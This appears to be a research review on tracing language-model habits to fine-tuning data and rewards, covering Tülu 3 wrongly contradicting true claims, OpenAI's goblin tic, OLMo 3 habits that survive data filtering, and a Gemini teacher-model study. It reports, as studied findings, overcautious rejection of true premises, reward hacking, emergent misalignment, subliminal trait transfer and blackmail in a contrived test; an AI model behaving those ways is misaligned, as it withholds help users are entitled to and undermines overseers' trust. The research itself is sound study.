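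The model applied this too broadly. When asked "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?", it replied that Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

An LLM judge searching the 250 examples for contradictions of true statements would find none, because the statements they contradict are false. A good influence function might rank these examples first, but the investigator would then see a list of accurate corrections. The data is missing questions of the same form about real inventions, so no ranking can include them.

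Murray and colleagues tested the explanation by retraining with three kinds of change to the data:

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Rejection of true inventions |
|---|---|
| Fewer of the 250 or so examples that reject false inventions | fell |
| More examples that accept true inventions | fell |
| The whole CoCoNot dataset excluded (about 11,000 prompts) | lower background rate |

In every condition, the models still rejected over 90% of the false inventions.

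The first change is a rather clean removal test, because the 250 examples are less than 0.03% of the full data, so shorter training can't explain the result. The cause therefore seems fairly concentrated in those examples, but not entirely. Leaving out CoCoNot made models contradict true statements less often with different numbers of invention examples, so its other prompts evidently also made the model quicker to contradict people.

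These experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning. The failures came from the released model, which had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning, and TURF doesn't search the data from those stages. When Murray and colleagues compared checkpoints for a few other habits, the later stages generally didn't remove a habit but sometimes strengthened it and sometimes weakened it, and they found no way to predict which. So the 250 examples are a demonstrated cause in the fine-tuned models and a likely one in the released model, where preference pairs that reward contradiction could also have contributed.

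### Why adding examples can work better than deleting them

The original data fit two rules, and nothing in them favors the right one. Suppose a developer adds 250 questions about real inventions, each with an ordinary, helpful answer.

| Rule the model could learn | Original examples it fits | Examples it fits after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every question of this form | 250 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
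| Reject the question only if its premise is false | 250 of 250 | 500 of 500 |

Before the addition, the cruder rule costs the model nothing. Afterward, a model that ignored the truth of the premise could do no better than reject at a fixed rate $p$. With $r$ rejections and $a$ acceptances, supervised fine-tuning would maximize

$$r\log p+a\log(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=r/(r+a)$, or one half in this case. Such a model would reject half of the real inventions and half of the false ones. A model that uses what it already knows about Watt and Franklin can fit all 500 examples, so training favors the better rule.

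The model's rejection rate for false inventions stayed above 90%, which is consistent with this account. If the added examples had merely made the model less inclined to contradict anyone, that rate should have fallen too.

Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples show this pattern, and 93% of the prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2 have a response containing the phrase. In a second experiment, Murray and colleagues varied the number of examples with the phrase and the number with it deleted. The trained model's use of the phrase varied with the mixture, roughly as a fixed rate $p$ would, and it never used the phrase if no training example did. Nothing about a problem determines whether the phrase belongs there, so the model has no better rule to learn, and extra examples without the phrase can only make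 it less frequent. Deleting the phrase from every response removes the habit completely and loses nothing useful.

Deleting the invention examples could do harm, because they teach the model to reject false premises. The harm looks small on this test, since even the models trained on fewer of these examples rejected nearly all the false inventions. But the test used false premises that the model could already spot, such as Watt inventing the airplane, so it wouldn't show the greater harm that deletion could do where they are harder to spot.

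Removing only part of a chunk can also leave the accidental link intact. *Emergent misalignment* data have the same structure, according to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026). A curator who collects insecure code determines both the task and the malicious character behind it, so every example, and therefore any subset, has both. To separate them, a developer needs examples from outside the chunk or a different context for the ones inside it. When the same kind of code appears in an educational setting, the model can attribute it to a teacher, and broad misalignment doesn't follow.

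Changing the context can itself be a repair. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when the model is in use. The trait can then become tied to the instruction instead of becoming a general habit. Bhalla and colleagues tried this after deliberately teaching Llama 3.1 8B five traits, including formality and overconfidence, through 5% of its fine-tuning and preference prompts. Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the traits. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was broad. For the invention questions, developers might use the instruction to tell the model that the premise is false, though nobody seems to have tried this.

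If the model doesn't know whether a premise is true, a balancing example that accepts it teaches the model to go along with claims it can't check, which is the habit CoCoNot was meant to prevent. The added questions should therefore be about facts the model already knows. As with the rewritten responses of Luo and colleagues, fixing the behavior with new examples doesn't prove that the old ones caused it. In the lightning-rod case, the evidence that they did comes from the removals.

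None of this explains Haiku's denial that 5+8=13. The training data for Claude and the other closed models aren't public, and although several of the researchers work at Anthropic, they traced failures only in Tülu 3. Their scoring instructions for the judge include a guess that developers may have overtrained assistants to resist hallucinations and conspiracy theories. If training data of that kind is responsible, adding true sums phrased as questions should reduce the denials, but only Anthropic could run that experiment on Haiku's own data.

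## The goblins in OpenAI's models, traced to a reward

Murray and colleagues found Tülu 3's failures by searching for them, whereas users and staff told OpenAI about a failure in its models, which had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one of the rewards used in reinforcement learning rather than to a set of training examples.

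### From complaints to one personality

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no base rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the words appeared. The company didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

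*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the conversation needs. A word count can't measure that connection, so a rising count doesn't prove that a model has a tic. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger rise in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked at its traffic and found that the mentions clustered in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, each of which sets a style. The "Nerdy" personality had a system prompt asking for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5%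 of responses produced the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78.$$

On average, the word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in other responses. If Nerdy responses tended to repeat the word, the ratio would be lower when counting only whether a response used it at least once.

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend for goblins would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but the concentration could still have come from the playful prompt, or from users who choose a nerdy assistant and perhaps ask it about fantasy games. The growth over time is better evidence that training played a part. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports from OpenAI's chart that mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881%, or about 40-fold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Neither the prompt nor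 its users are likely to have changed that much between two releases.

Without the traffic data, it was easy to look for the habit in the wrong place. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a test run just before OpenAI published its explanation. Several GPT models were each asked ten times to name a creature starting with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten tries when invited to talk about fantasy and adventure. The post leaned against the theory that the habit came from training on rewards. But a habit that appears in 1% of responses has less than a 10% chance of appearing in ten tries, and naming an animal isn't the same as using one in a metaphor. OLMo 2's harmful compliance was similarly hard to find without the word limits that triggered it.

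### A reward that favored the words

OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow a personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same avoids mistaking the task's effect for the reward's, since a task about a fantasy game might produce both more goblins and higher scores. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favored the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

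That figure is a share of datasets, not of outputs, and OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets consistent with it is 21, with a positive difference in 16. If the words had no effect on the reward and each dataset were equally likely to show a positive or negative difference, at least 16 of 21 would be positive 1.3% of the time. However, Codex may have compared many rewards, and if it compared 20 that the words didn't affect, at least one would reach 16 of 21 nearly a quarter of the time. A coincidence is less likely because OpenAI already suspected personality training.

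The comparison also doesn't show why the scores were higher. The scoring system may have rewarded mentions of creatures, or it may have rewarded playful answers, which happened to contain more goblins. OpenAI could test which is true without any training by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in existing answers and scoring them again.

Reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit in both cases, because it makes a whole answer likelier, including words that had nothing to do with its score. For a word $w$ and answers $y$ with reward $r(y)$, what matters to a first approximation is the difference

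$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)\mid w\in y]-\mathbb{E}[r(y)\mid w\notin y].$$

Even a small difference can add up. If each training step raised the odds of "goblin" by 1%, the odds would be 40 times as high after about 370 steps.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. The team therefore tracked the words over training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions, though the words could still be much rarer without the prompt. For example, a rise from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it would both be tenfold.

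Equal relative growth is what we'd expect if training changed something that all prompts share. A language model gives every possible next token a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If training adds the same amount $\delta$ to the logit of "goblin" in every context, its probability $p$ changes to $p'$ according to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The odds grow by the same factor everywhere, whatever they were before.

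OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is a reasonable inference, but any other part of the training that encouraged goblins under every prompt would produce the same pattern. PC Gamer reports that in the released models, mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 737% under the Quirky personality and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. A single shared factor would have raised them all, so it can't fully explain these figures. The figures don't contradict the measurements from training, though, because different people use each personality.

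OpenAI's case prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to test when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they fine-tuned small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model. The habit spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some training prompts it mostly appeared only under that prompt. They repeated this with three other behaviors and found that habits tended to spread less when the model's activations under the training prompt were further from those under its default prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

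A playful persona was one of the prompts that confined a trained habit fairly well. After training under it, goblin mentions were 62 percentage points more common with that prompt than with the others on average. ChatGPT's goblins also remained far more common under the Nerdy personality. But Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit with supervised fine-tuning, so their result shows that a habit can spread between prompts, not that OpenAI's reward caused the spread in ChatGPT.

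The habit probably also spread through supervised fine-tuning data. Developers often fine-tune a model on text that another model wrote, and the new model can inherit the other's habits. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors playful answers, some of those answers mention goblins, and the model learns to mention them more often. Some of its outputs then become supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthens the habit. If those examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins as part of its ordinary style.

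A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even without Nerdy. Both facts fit the loop. However, OpenAI doesn't say what share of these examples came from models trained on the reward, or how often the words would appear in such data anyway.

Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can make later habits spread further across prompts. When they taught a model the goblin habit under its default prompt before training it on goblins under another, the gap between the second prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Most of this drop is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins by default. But the gap also shrank when the first stage taught a different behavior.

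### Why the fine-tuning data would have misled an investigator

An investigator who had GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples but knew nothing about the reward could find the examples with goblins by a simple word search, and influence functions might well rank them highly too. If she removed them, retrained the model on the remaining examples and found fewer goblins in its output, she would have good evidence that they contributed to the habit, but she still wouldn't know that the habit came from the reward.

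In the notation from the start, a trait score is $T(A(D))$, and the reward is part of the training procedure $A$, not the data $D$. Scoring or removing examples compares different versions of $D$ while keeping $A$ fixed, so it can't identify a reward as the cause, however accurate the scores are. It can only find the examples that pass the habit from one model to the next.

The mistake would become visible after the next round of reinforcement learning. Suppose filtering the data leaves "goblin" in 0.1% of Nerdy answers, and the reward then raises the rate 40-fold. The repair would seem to have worked if the model were tested right after fine-tuning, but the finished model would use the word in 4% of Nerdy answers. An investigator who suspects a loop like this should therefore test the model after every training stage.

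The reward doesn't explain the first goblins either. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

### The missing retraining

OpenAI reports no training run that isolates the effect of the reward. The traffic shows where the habit was concentrated, and the audit shows that the Nerdy reward favored it. The claims that the reward *caused* the rise and that reused outputs then spread it are inferences. OpenAI could test them by training four versions of a model from the same starting point.

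| | Goblin examples kept | Goblin examples filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward kept** | The habit should appear | Can the reward produce it alone? |
| **Nerdy reward removed** | Can the examples sustain it alone? | The habit should nearly vanish |

If goblins remained common in the last version, something else in the training would have to be encouraging them. The filtered versions would also need a control with examples removed at random. Four full training runs of a leading model would be very expensive, but a smaller model or a short continuation of training might be enough.

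Removing the whole reward would also remove the incentive to be nerdy, and goblins might decline just because the model had become less playful. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more precise test, on a trait that passes from a judge to a model through the judge's scores. The experiment removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges and kept the part they shared. In both settings tested, the model still learned the required format, but the trait no longer transferred. The removed part accounted for only a few percent of the reward's variance. An equivalent test for the goblins would use a reward that still favors a nerdy style but gives the same score whether or not an answer mentions a creature.

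### Four repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring the personality changed what users saw without requiring a change to the model. If everyone who used Nerdy had switched to the other settings and seen goblin mentions at the usual rate for those settings, total mentions would have fallen to $33.3/0.975$, or about 34% of their earlier level.

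For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. It made sense to do both, because the reward could otherwise produce new mentions of goblins, and a model could still learn the habit from the old examples. However, a filter that only checks for words can also remove good data, such as stories about trolls.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Willison (2026) published the wording the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction begins, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", with an exception for when they are clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI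 also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction.

PC Gamer calls the instruction a band-aid that leaves the root cause in place. This is true of GPT-5.5, since the instruction doesn't change its weights, but PC Gamer overlooks that OpenAI removed the reward for later models. Whoever writes the instruction also has to anticipate how a habit will appear. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. A search for creature words wouldn't have found that drawing.

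Another possible fix is to keep the reward but stop its effects from spreading. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty during training when the model's responses drift from those of a reference persona. In a reinforcement-learning test, this cut reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a shortcut, from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried. The model also kept its gains in accuracy. A developer could perhaps use the ordinary assistant as the reference and train a nerdy personality without changing the default one.

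*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, points out that OpenAI had an unusually easy habit to trace, because anyone can search for a single noun. Slight overconfidence caused by a reward could spread in the same way, but there would be no word to count in the traffic or filter from the data. It's also hard to tell from outside OpenAI how well the goblin repairs worked. OpenAI published its account before it had results from a model trained after the repairs, and Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models as of October 2026.

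## OLMo 3 habits that survive filtering

OpenAI could search its data for a noun, but most habits of an AI assistant are harder to search for. A model may, for example, present both sides of every question or tell upset users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven such habits to the supervised fine-tuning data of OLMo 3. They expected that deleting the 5% or 10% of examples most responsible for a habit would remove it, but filtering worked clearly only for refusal.

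### A cheaper copy of the fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-parameter model just before supervised fine-tuning, when it had been through pretraining and *midtraining*, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.27 million examples in the fine-tuning set for the "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Retraining on all of them many times would have taken far too much compute, so Rosser and Lee dropped examples longer than 8,192 tokens, sampled about 25,000 of the rest in the original proportions, and trained a low-rank adapter of rank 64.

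This "speed-run" model learned the format well. The share of responses with a single, clean break between reasoning and answer rose from 35% to 98%. But it was still a poor assistant, and only 49% of its answers passed a test for being usable and in role, compared with 98% for Ai2's released model and 14.5% for the midtrained model.

To find habits worth tracing, Rosser and Lee questioned the models directly and also used SURF, the search tool from the Tülu 3 work. They chose these seven, all of which differed between the midtrained and fine-tuned models:

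- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- siding with the Chinese government
- validating the user's feelings
- refusing possibly harmful requests and redirecting the user

They wrote 100 test questions for each habit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a rubric.

Ai2 had already tried to filter out one of these habits, but it remained. Two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the responses in the data, and Ettinger and colleagues describe removing examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

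### The judge and the probe

Rosser and Lee scored every example with four methods: an LLM judge, a probe, EK-FAC, and a comparison of activation shifts modeled on Goodfire's work with OLMo 2.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rates one training example at a time, from −5 to 5. For validating feelings, the rubric gives 5 to a response that says outright that the user's feelings are valid and −5 to one that sticks to the facts. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the example's topic and look for indirect influence, such as accepting a flawed premise, deferring to the user, hedging, or reasoning uncritically. Most ordinary responses should score 0. The judge explains its reasoning before it gives a rating. Rosser and Lee refined the prompt on 100 examples, using Claude Opus 4.6's ratings as the correct answers.

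That list of signals suits a habit like flattery but fits bold text poorly, because nothing in it concerns formatting and only the rubric changed between habits. Scoring ordinary responses at 0 could also weaken the removal test. If only 3% of the examples got a positive score, an investigator deleting the top 10% would have to choose the other 7% essentially at random from the examples tied at zero.

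For the probe, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrote some responses that should score 5 on a habit's rubric and others that should score −5. Rosser and Lee recorded the average activations $h$ for each response and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a response belongs to the high-scoring group:

$$P(\text{high}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

A penalty keeps the weights $w$ small, which makes the regression less likely to latch onto accidental differences between the two groups. The score of a training example $x$ is then

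$$s(x)=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\big(h(x)-\mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector over the training examples. Subtracting $\mu$ shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The probe is therefore a raw projection onto a trait direction, and it differs from a persona vector only in how researchers find the direction.

A persona vector is the difference between two groups' average activations. Logistic regression also accounts for how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose the averages differ by $(1,1)$, so the persona vector is $(1,1)$, but the second number has four times the variance of the first. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed within each group, the regression gives a direction close to $(1,\,0.25)$, because the second number separates the groups less reliably.

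Of the scoring methods, the judge cost the most to run, followed by EK-FAC, which took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs. Retraining cost more than the scoring.

### Risky financial advice as a positive control

If filtering fails on real data, the scores might be inaccurate. Rosser and Lee checked this with their risky-finance mixture of 6,000 bad examples and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the ordinary conversations alone caused no emergent misalignment. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples, retrained, and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. GPT-4o judged the answers for misalignment.

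| Examples removed | Bad examples found | Bad share of what remained | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 49.7% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 29.2% | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 32.4% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 23.6% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.00% |
| All the bad examples | 100% | 0% | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here. EK-FAC may not have worked at all. With 800 sampled answers per model, the standard error of the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is

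$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1215\times0.8785+0.1394\times0.8606}{800}}\approx0.017.$$

The gap is 1.8 percentage points, or about one standard error. If the two models were equally misaligned, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly three times in ten.

The true uncertainty is larger. None of the table's nonzero percentages corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 800, so the judge probably discarded some answers as incoherent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar test that drops answers scoring below 50 out of 100 for coherence and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment.

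More importantly, the calculation accounts only for variation from sampling answers. The table gives one figure per method and doesn't show how much it would vary across repeated training runs. If the misalignment rate had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the standard error for comparing two single runs would be about 4.5 points. The activation method's 7.8-point advantage over random removal would shrink from five standard errors to fewer than two.

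EK-FAC also found 191 more bad examples than the activation method, but filtering with it left twice as much misalignment. Random variation in the sampled answers can't explain the 6-point gap, though variation between training runs might. Kowal and colleagues reported much better results with influence functions on their own data mixtures, in which half the examples were bad.

This control is also easier than the real problem. The good and bad examples come from different sources and mostly cover different topics, so even a search for words like "invest" would probably separate them well. Success on this control doesn't show that the judge can find a few dozen influential examples among 25,000.

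### Removing a tenth or a quarter of the data

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples for each habit and method from the real fine-tuning data, and then the top 25%. They compared each result with removing the same number of examples at random. At 10%, filtering beat random removal only for refusal, apart from one misleading result. At 25%, it did little better. Refusal fell substantially, especially with the judge and the probe, and the probe was much cheaper.

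The training run that used the probe for ethical frameworks turned out badly, so its large apparent reduction in the habit was misleading. The model scored like the midtrained one on all the other habits too. Measuring only the target habit would have made the repair look successful.

For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also used the judge to remove progressively more data. The habit declined as the dataset shrank, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random.

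The most surprising failure is that the model used the phrase "your feelings are valid" as often after a 10% removal as before. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling" at all, so the 2,500 removed examples could have included all of these. It would be useful to find the 300 examples with a plain word search, delete them and retrain. If the phrase then disappeared, the attribution methods must have missed the relevant examples.

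With 100 answers per habit, these tests can't detect small effects. If a habit appears in half the answers, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 points. The tests would miss an improvement like the 5 points Paulo and colleagues got by removing the most influential career advice. But Rosser and Lee were looking for a habit to mostly disappear, and the tests could have detected that.

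### Coding problems bring out most of the habits

Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned the midtrained model on only coding problems and, separately, on only science and reasoning problems. Six of the seven habits still appeared, though the habits of using bold text and validating feelings were weaker. The coding problems presumably include very few examples of comforting distressed users or discussing politics.

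Most of these habits therefore seem to have diffuse causes, which Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes as poorly suited to attribution.

Training on only coding or only reasoning data didn't increase refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal increased and exceeded the level in the model trained on everything except the top 10%. The high-ranking examples are therefore sufficient to teach refusal to a model that is otherwise learning only to code. A random quarter of the data would have been a useful control, since it would also contain some refusals.

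The makeup of the dataset helps explain why refusal is different. Three safety collections supply about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 4%. A sample of 25,000 in the same proportions contains about 1,000 safety examples, so deleting the top 2,500 could in principle remove them all. Few examples outside those collections teach the model to refuse.

### Bold text after stripping the bold

Stripping the bold from the training responses didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. This should have been the easiest habit to remove, because a program can delete the bold markup.

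This is hard to reconcile with how supervised fine-tuning works, because every training response without bold makes the bold marker less likely wherever the model might have put one. In the Tülu 3 experiments, the model never wrote "I hope it is correct" when no training response contained the phrase. One possible explanation is that the model already gave bold a low probability in the contexts it trained on, so training could reduce it only slightly. The reasoning traces also contain many more tokens than the answers, and may have dominated the training.

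The result may also be wrong. A commenter on the post quickly tried to replicate it with Claude's help and found that stripping the bold did help when done on the right data. The commenter thought that Rosser and Lee had stripped only the coding examples, although the post describes stripping the training data in general. If only the coding data lost its bold, the result would be much easier to explain, because a model can learn to write plain answers about code and still use bold elsewhere.

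The commenter also couldn't reproduce the original rise in bold text from 29% to 96% during fine-tuning. With prompts in chat format, the midtrained model already used bold in 69% of its answers. This suggests that the size of the shift depends heavily on how researchers prompt the midtrained model. It doesn't refute the original result, because the commenter used different questions and warned that the replication could contain subtle errors.

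### Spread through the data or already in the model

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why filtering failed. The first is that fine-tuning teaches the habits through faint features spread over nearly all the examples. The second is that the midtrained model already contains one or more assistant characters with these habits, and almost any chat data brings such a character out. Under the second explanation, coding problems would make the model present both sides of political questions because they teach it to act as an assistant, and the assistant character it adopts already does that.

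The second explanation resembles the persona selection model, which *Story Imprinting* (2026) attributes to Marks and colleagues. On that account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Researchers extracted a direction for the assistant character from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer their base versions, which had not yet had assistant training. The steered models tended to complete sentences such as "My job is to" with descriptions of helpful kinds of people.

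*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found usable directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions could still steer the finished assistant. This shows that the model represents such traits early, but not that coding problems activate them. The study didn't test any of the seven habits.

OLMo 3 had many chances to learn about assistants before fine-tuning. According to Ettinger and colleagues, its midtraining data include 1.45 million documents from Tülu 3's instruction data, 58 times the number of examples in the speed run. Reasoning traces make up roughly another 8% of the midtraining tokens. Ai2 included this material to prepare the model for later training. Deleting 2,500 fine-tuning examples can't undo what the model learned from over a million similar ones during midtraining.

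Refusal complicates this explanation. Tülu 3's instruction data also contain refusals, so the midtrained model had presumably seen many of them, yet coding data didn't bring refusal out. Perhaps the coding examples select a compliant character, because the assistant in them always does what the user asks.

### Making the midtrained model act as an assistant

If the midtrained model already has the habits, they should appear whenever it manages to act as an assistant. Rosser and Lee tested this in two ways. They started the model's reasoning with "Okay, ", as many of its own reasoning traces do, and they separately compared only answers that were usable and in role.

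| Habit | After training on coding alone | Midtrained model helped into the assistant role | Filtering the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no increase | no increase with "Okay, " | worked |
| Validating feelings | weaker | part of the gap remained | mostly failed |
| Bold text | weaker | part of the gap remained | mostly failed |
| The other four | appeared | gap largely or fully closed | mostly failed |

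Three habits stand out in both middle columns, which is decent evidence that fine-tuning contributed something specific to them. The other four look like generic chatbot behavior.

In another test, Rosser and Lee took responses in which Ai2's fine-tuned model showed a habit, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had both the fine-tuned and midtrained models continue them. For most habits, the midtrained model continued much as the fine-tuned one did. Validating feelings and refusing were again the exceptions. This test slightly favors the second explanation, because the midtrained model starts with text the fine-tuned model wrote, and such a model is best at continuing text in the same style.

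The weakness of the midtrained model also affects how we should read the original shifts. Let $a$ be the share of answers in which a model acts as an assistant, $q$ the rate of a habit in those answers, and $r$ its rate in the rest. The measured rate is

$$T=aq+(1-a)r.$$

If $q$ were 60% for every model and $r$ were zero, the measured values of $a$ would put the habit in 9% of the midtrained model's answers, 29% of the speed run's and 59% of the released model's. A trait panel would show a large shift, even though the assistant's character was the same in all three. Filtering for the habit can't undo this shift, because it comes from learning the role. Removing examples at random would also reduce it, by leaving less data to learn the role from, which would explain why the two curves for the both-sides habit fell together.

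Comparing just the in-role answers should correct for this, but only 4 to 30 of the midtrained model's 100 answers were in-role, depending on the habit.

### Starting before midtraining

A better test starts from a model that hasn't seen the midtraining data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, which acted as a usable assistant only 0.6% of the time. It needed four times as much training as the midtrained model to become coherent, but then showed mostly the same habits.

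They repeated the removals for two habits, presenting both sides and validating feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, most noticeably when they removed 10% of the data to reduce validating feelings. Training on a narrow slice of the data also reproduced the full set of habits less well than it had when they started from the midtrained checkpoint. The second explanation predicts both results, since a model without a well-formed assistant character has to learn more from the fine-tuning examples.

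But the improvement was modest, and part of it may reflect the same problem as before, since models that scored lower on the habits often scored lower on the assistant test too. If removing data made an already shaky assistant less coherent, its habits would weaken too. Pretraining text from the web may also include many chatbot conversations, in which case starting earlier only partly removes the ready-made character.

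### When the cause is in scattered tokens

The first explanation also remains possible, because Rosser and Lee scored and removed only whole examples. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. A teacher model trained to prefer a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal.

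Weckbecker and colleagues ranked the data by attribution score and trained separate models on the top and bottom tenths. On OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole sequences made almost no difference for two of the three animals, whichever method they used. Ranking single tokens worked better. Across three models with three animals each, the gap between the top and bottom tenths of tokens ranked by EK-FAC ranged from 0.25 to 1.3 times the full effect of fine-tuning. For one model and animal, training on only the top 10% of tokens had as much effect as training on all of them. These results are averages over ten training seeds, so they are more reliable than most in this field.

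Their suggested explanation is that a few important tokens are scattered over many sequences, and averaging over a whole sequence hides them. The same could be true of OLMo 3's reasoning traces, which are much longer than a list of ten numbers. If so, a habit could be spread across many examples but concentrated in a small share of their tokens, and a developer could remove it by excluding those tokens from the training loss. However, number sequences are very different from chat data, and the token scores worked much better for some animals than others.

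The speed run's results may not hold at full scale. Training a rank-64 adapter on 25,000 examples may mostly bring out habits the model already has, while full fine-tuning on 2.27 million examples has more opportunity to teach new ones. Filtering could therefore be more effective at full scale. It could also be harder, because the 50 or so examples that validate feelings would become about 4,500, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them if a few dozen were enough to teach the habit.

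Deleting more examples is unlikely to settle which explanation is right, since both predict that the habits will mostly survive. A better test is to have another model rewrite all the responses to the same prompts. The habits should then change if they come from faint features of the original responses, but mostly stay the same if they belong to an assistant character that OLMo 3 learned earlier.

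## Gemini traits that follow the teacher model

In June 2026, Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on responses that different teacher models had written to the same prompts. The study covered three traits: blackmail in a contrived test, doubt about the current date, and distress when a user keeps saying the model is wrong. Deleting examples had little effect, as with most of OLMo 3's habits. But the blackmail and the doubt about the date largely depended on which teacher model wrote the responses.

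### How much of Gemini's behavior comes from fine-tuning

The team had good reason to look at supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a companion post from Google DeepMind, compared two kinds of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash models. One kind had only been pretrained and then fine-tuned on Gemini's own data, while the production models had also been through reinforcement learning. Both scored similarly on most of the safety tests, which covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, and cheating on a task where the model has to speed up an algorithm but can't edit the file that times it.

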